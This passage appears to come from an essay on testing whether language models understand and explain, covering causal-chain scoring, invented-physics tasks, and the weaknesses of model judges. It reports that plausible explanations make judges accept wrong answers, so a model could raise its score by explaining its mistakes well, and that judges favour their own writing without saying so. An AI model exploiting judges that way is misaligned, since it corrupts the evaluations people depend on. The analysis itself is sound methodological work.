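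GPT-5.4 does the marking. It splits an answer into separate claims and draws an arrow from one claim to another wherever the answer seems to present the first as leading to the second. It then gives two scores:

process score = causal arrows that the answer's text clearly supports / all causal arrows

rubric score = average mark out of 10 on requirements written for that question / 10

The final score is the average of the two, as a percentage. One question asks what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. A model answered that the Allies would have won anyway but that women's rights might have advanced sooner. The answer scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five requirements, so its rubric score was 50%. It got the 3 because it didn't describe any earlier change that would have led the armed forces to accept women as combat pilots.

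That is a gap in the explanation. But the answer also lost marks for not comparing the Americans with Soviet women pilots, although the prompt had only asked the model to answer "carefully and directly". The model therefore lost some marks because it didn't guess what the examiners wanted.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. The others scored between 52.0% and 56.3%. Newer models have since replaced the top two. All six did better on science and technology than on history and society. Among answers that scored below 60%, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported step in the causal chain.

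The researchers conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning. The scores alone don't establish this, because they report no scores for people, and a historian answering in a few paragraphs might also leave out steps. The marking was also strict, since GPT-5.4 was told to reject an arrow unless the text clearly supported it and to give the lower mark when in doubt. Three human audits accepted 88.7% to 92.3% of the arrows, so roughly one arrow in ten may have been the parser's mistake rather than the model's.

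The process score doesn't test whether a causal claim is true. An answer could say that without smartphones, paper would have become free, and that people would therefore have read more books. The arrow would count as supported because both claims and the link between them are clear. The judge can penalise such nonsense under the rubric, but only after noticing it.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than one point, and answers that only restated the question scored 6.0%. When Claude Sonnet 5 marked the answers instead, the six models ranked in the same order, and their scores changed by 0.63 points on average.

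### Physics with the laws changed

Zhang's test of imaginary worlds has right answers, because Zhang chose each world's rules. The models had to find these rules, rewrite them in a form someone else could apply, and then use them to predict new cases. Each stage took place in a new session, and only the written results of earlier stages carried over.

To pass a trial, a model had to pass each of these three stages. In the F = mv world, where force is proportional to speed, and in the Aristotelian one, its rules also had to be compact and well organised. Zhang ran five trials per model in each world:

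| Trials passed | F = mv | Aristotle's physics | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The totals don't show that the models failed for very different reasons. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini used the ordinary law, F = ma, in four of its five trials. If only the physics had counted, nine of the 15 trials would have passed.

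In Decay World, every closed system loses 1% of its measurable state each second, whether that is the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup or the speed of a spinning top. The models made 60 numerical predictions there. All 60 had the right direction, and 37 also had the right amount. In the other 23, the model had usually treated energy as the quantity that decays.

Suppose a pendulum starts with a swing of 10 degrees. After 100 seconds in Decay World, the swing is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 degrees. The energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its angle, so a model that took 1% a second off the energy instead of the swing would predict 10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.1 degrees. The pendulum slows down in both answers, but the second mixes the new law with ordinary physics. None of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world contained this kind of error, so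 the models could calculate with a single altered law. They had more trouble applying one law across several areas of physics.

The score of zero makes the models' performance in Decay World look worse than it was. Each trial had four numerical predictions, and the models got 62% of all such predictions right. If successes were independent, they would get all four right only about 14% of the time, even without mistakes at any other stage. Five trials per model are also too few to rank the models reliably.

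In part of the scoring, Zhang banned words such as "gravity" and "friction", and penalised models for naming a banned idea even if they did so only to reject it. In the Aristotelian world, Claude was penalised for writing that it would not silently assume the standard answer, that a feather falls just like an iron ball. A physicist who understood both theories might well have written the same thing.

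### When the judge is also a model

People seldom have time to score thousands of explanations, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. In *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), for example, a judge model rated explanations of simulated epidemics and supply chains on a scale of 1 to 5 for completeness, logic, scientific soundness and faithfulness.

Zhang used two judges, Claude and a GPT model, and had a human settle the cases where they disagreed. The human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 such cases in the Aristotelian world, but with Claude in 10 of 12 in the F = mv world, so a judge chosen for its results in one world would have been the worse choice for the other.

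In Decay World, the GPT judge also reported banned words that weren't in the answer, or objected to words that weren't on the list. Of its 18 verdicts in disputed cases, 16 contained such an error. The human still agreed with six of the 18, so at least four verdicts were right even though the reasons given for them were faulty.

A good-sounding explanation can also make a judge accept a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, either alone or with a short explanation that supported it. The averages were:

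| | Answer alone | With an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that judges rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers that judges rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would miss most of the problem. Irrelevant filler text didn't have this effect, and persuasive rhetoric didn't increase acceptance any more than a plain justification did. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

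The questions were about images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for written explanations of the tides. But the result is a good reason to mark the answer separately from the explanation, because otherwise a model could raise its score by explaining its mistakes well.

Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to quality. *The Silent Judge* (2025) cites evidence that model judges favour longer answers and their own writing. In its own experiments, two judges were more likely to choose an answer labelled "New", and they rarely mentioned the label when explaining their choice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticises researchers for usually checking whether judges' explanations are coherent or stable, rather than whether they reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

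Human examiners are more reliable in some respects. When language models took a Polish legal exam in 2025, the examining committee praised their style but found that none had written a consistent, logically sound judgment based on the right provisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) warns that such writing could mislead non-lawyers into thinking it is legally correct.

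Human examiners can disagree widely about the same answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that one examiner scored 1 and another scored 7. The answer reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that decided the case. One examiner thought this left the reasoning without its main step, while the other thought the section was implicit. Three model judges scored the answer between 5.5 and 6. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because the examiners disagreed about what a good legal explanation has to include.

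### Remembered and unexpected explanations

A model may produce a good explanation from memory. Barman and colleagues suggest keeping test answers off the internet and asking for unusual comparisons, such as why one patient recovered and another didn't. WhatIfBench is vulnerable to recall because its questions come from public sources, including *xkcd What If* and Quora. The researchers reworded the questions, but a model trained on a long discussion of one may still recognise it. Zhang's invented laws avoid this problem for now, but Zhang has published the prompts and the models' responses, so later models may have been trained on them.

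Testers also have to allow for correct explanations they didn't expect. *CommonWhy* (2026) contains why-questions and accepts an answer if GPT-4o judges it logically equivalent to any explanation on a list. This is fairer than requiring one wording, or even one cause, but a model still gets no credit for a good explanation that isn't on the list. A rubric like WhatIfBench's allows more freedom but relies more on the judge.

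Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what an explanation enables someone to do, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their edited prompts. Barman and colleagues apply a similar idea to teaching. Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an AI understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a person so well that a referee can't tell the teacher's explanations from the student's. Barman and colleagues point out that the AI would also pass if both sets of explanations were equally wrong. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions each time. An improvement is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but weaker evidence that the teacher understood them, since a textbook can also improve a student's score. Barman and colleagues therefore propose testing the teacher separately.

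### What a score could refute

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's capabilities. How relevant a score is to a claim about language models depends on what the claim is about.

Claims that models can't do something are the easiest to refute, since one clear success is enough. Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence for or against claims about what is inside a model. Probes and activation edits test those claims more directly.

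Testing the claim that models understand, but not as people do, requires a different kind of score. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning. Many of the experiments used questions with no right answer, such as who is to blame when several people helped to cause an accident. They measured how closely the models' average answers matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on written experiments, while the reliability of people's answers was 0.93. This is good evidence that models' judgements differ from people's, but even a perfect match would not show that models and people reach their judgements in the same way.

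Scores provide almost no evidence about whether a system meets requirements that concern its history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. If you think the system understands Alex but not Alex B., no test of it could show the difference, because it would give the same answers about both.

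Conscious experience is similarly hard to test, because researchers have no accepted way to measure it and a system without it might give the same answers. Intentions are slightly easier to test if interpretationism is right, but a good score won't persuade anyone who thinks an intention is more than a pattern of behaviour.

| Claim | What it predicts | What score would count against it | Could any score refute it? |
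|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules is never enough for understanding | Nothing about scores, since Searle's room answers perfectly | None | No |
| A system trained only on text can't mean anything by its words | Bender and Koller expected their octopus to fail in unfamiliar situations | Sensible replies in such situations | It could refute the prediction, but not the claim about meaning |
| Models' words refer to nothing, because models intend nothing | Nothing definite, though unstable answers about what an invented name stands for would fit | Stable answers every time | Hardly, unless intentions are a matter of behaviour |
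| Models have no internal model of what they write about | Poor results where shortcuts fail, and no matching change in output after activation edits | Success on new cases that shortcuts can't explain | Only indirectly |
| Models recite or match patterns, and don't reason | Large drops on easy variations that people can manage | High scores on variations chosen in advance | Yes |
| Observation alone can't settle what an intervention would do | Nothing about a model that has read about causes | None, since this is a theorem | No, though a score could show that it doesn't stop language models |
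| Models can only repeat causal facts from their training text | Failure on newly invented systems | Correct causal diagrams of such systems | Yes |
| Models predict but can't explain | Wrong or inconsistent answers to new why and what-if questions | Consistently right answers, marked by reliable judges | Yes, if explaining is an ability |
| Models can't invent a new explanation | Only recombinations of known ideas | A successful theory that experts agree is new | Yes, if both sides first agree on what counts as new |
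| Models can't explain their own answers | Their explanations predict their behaviour no better than an outsider's | A clear advantage over explanations from other models | Partly, since access to internal states also needs evidence from inside |
| Models understand, but not as humans do | Different patterns of answers | A match as close as people's answers allow | It could refute a difference in answers, but not in mechanism |
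| Understanding requires the right causal history | Nothing, since systems with different histories can give the same answers | None | No |
| Understanding requires conscious experience | Nothing that anyone can yet measure | None | No |
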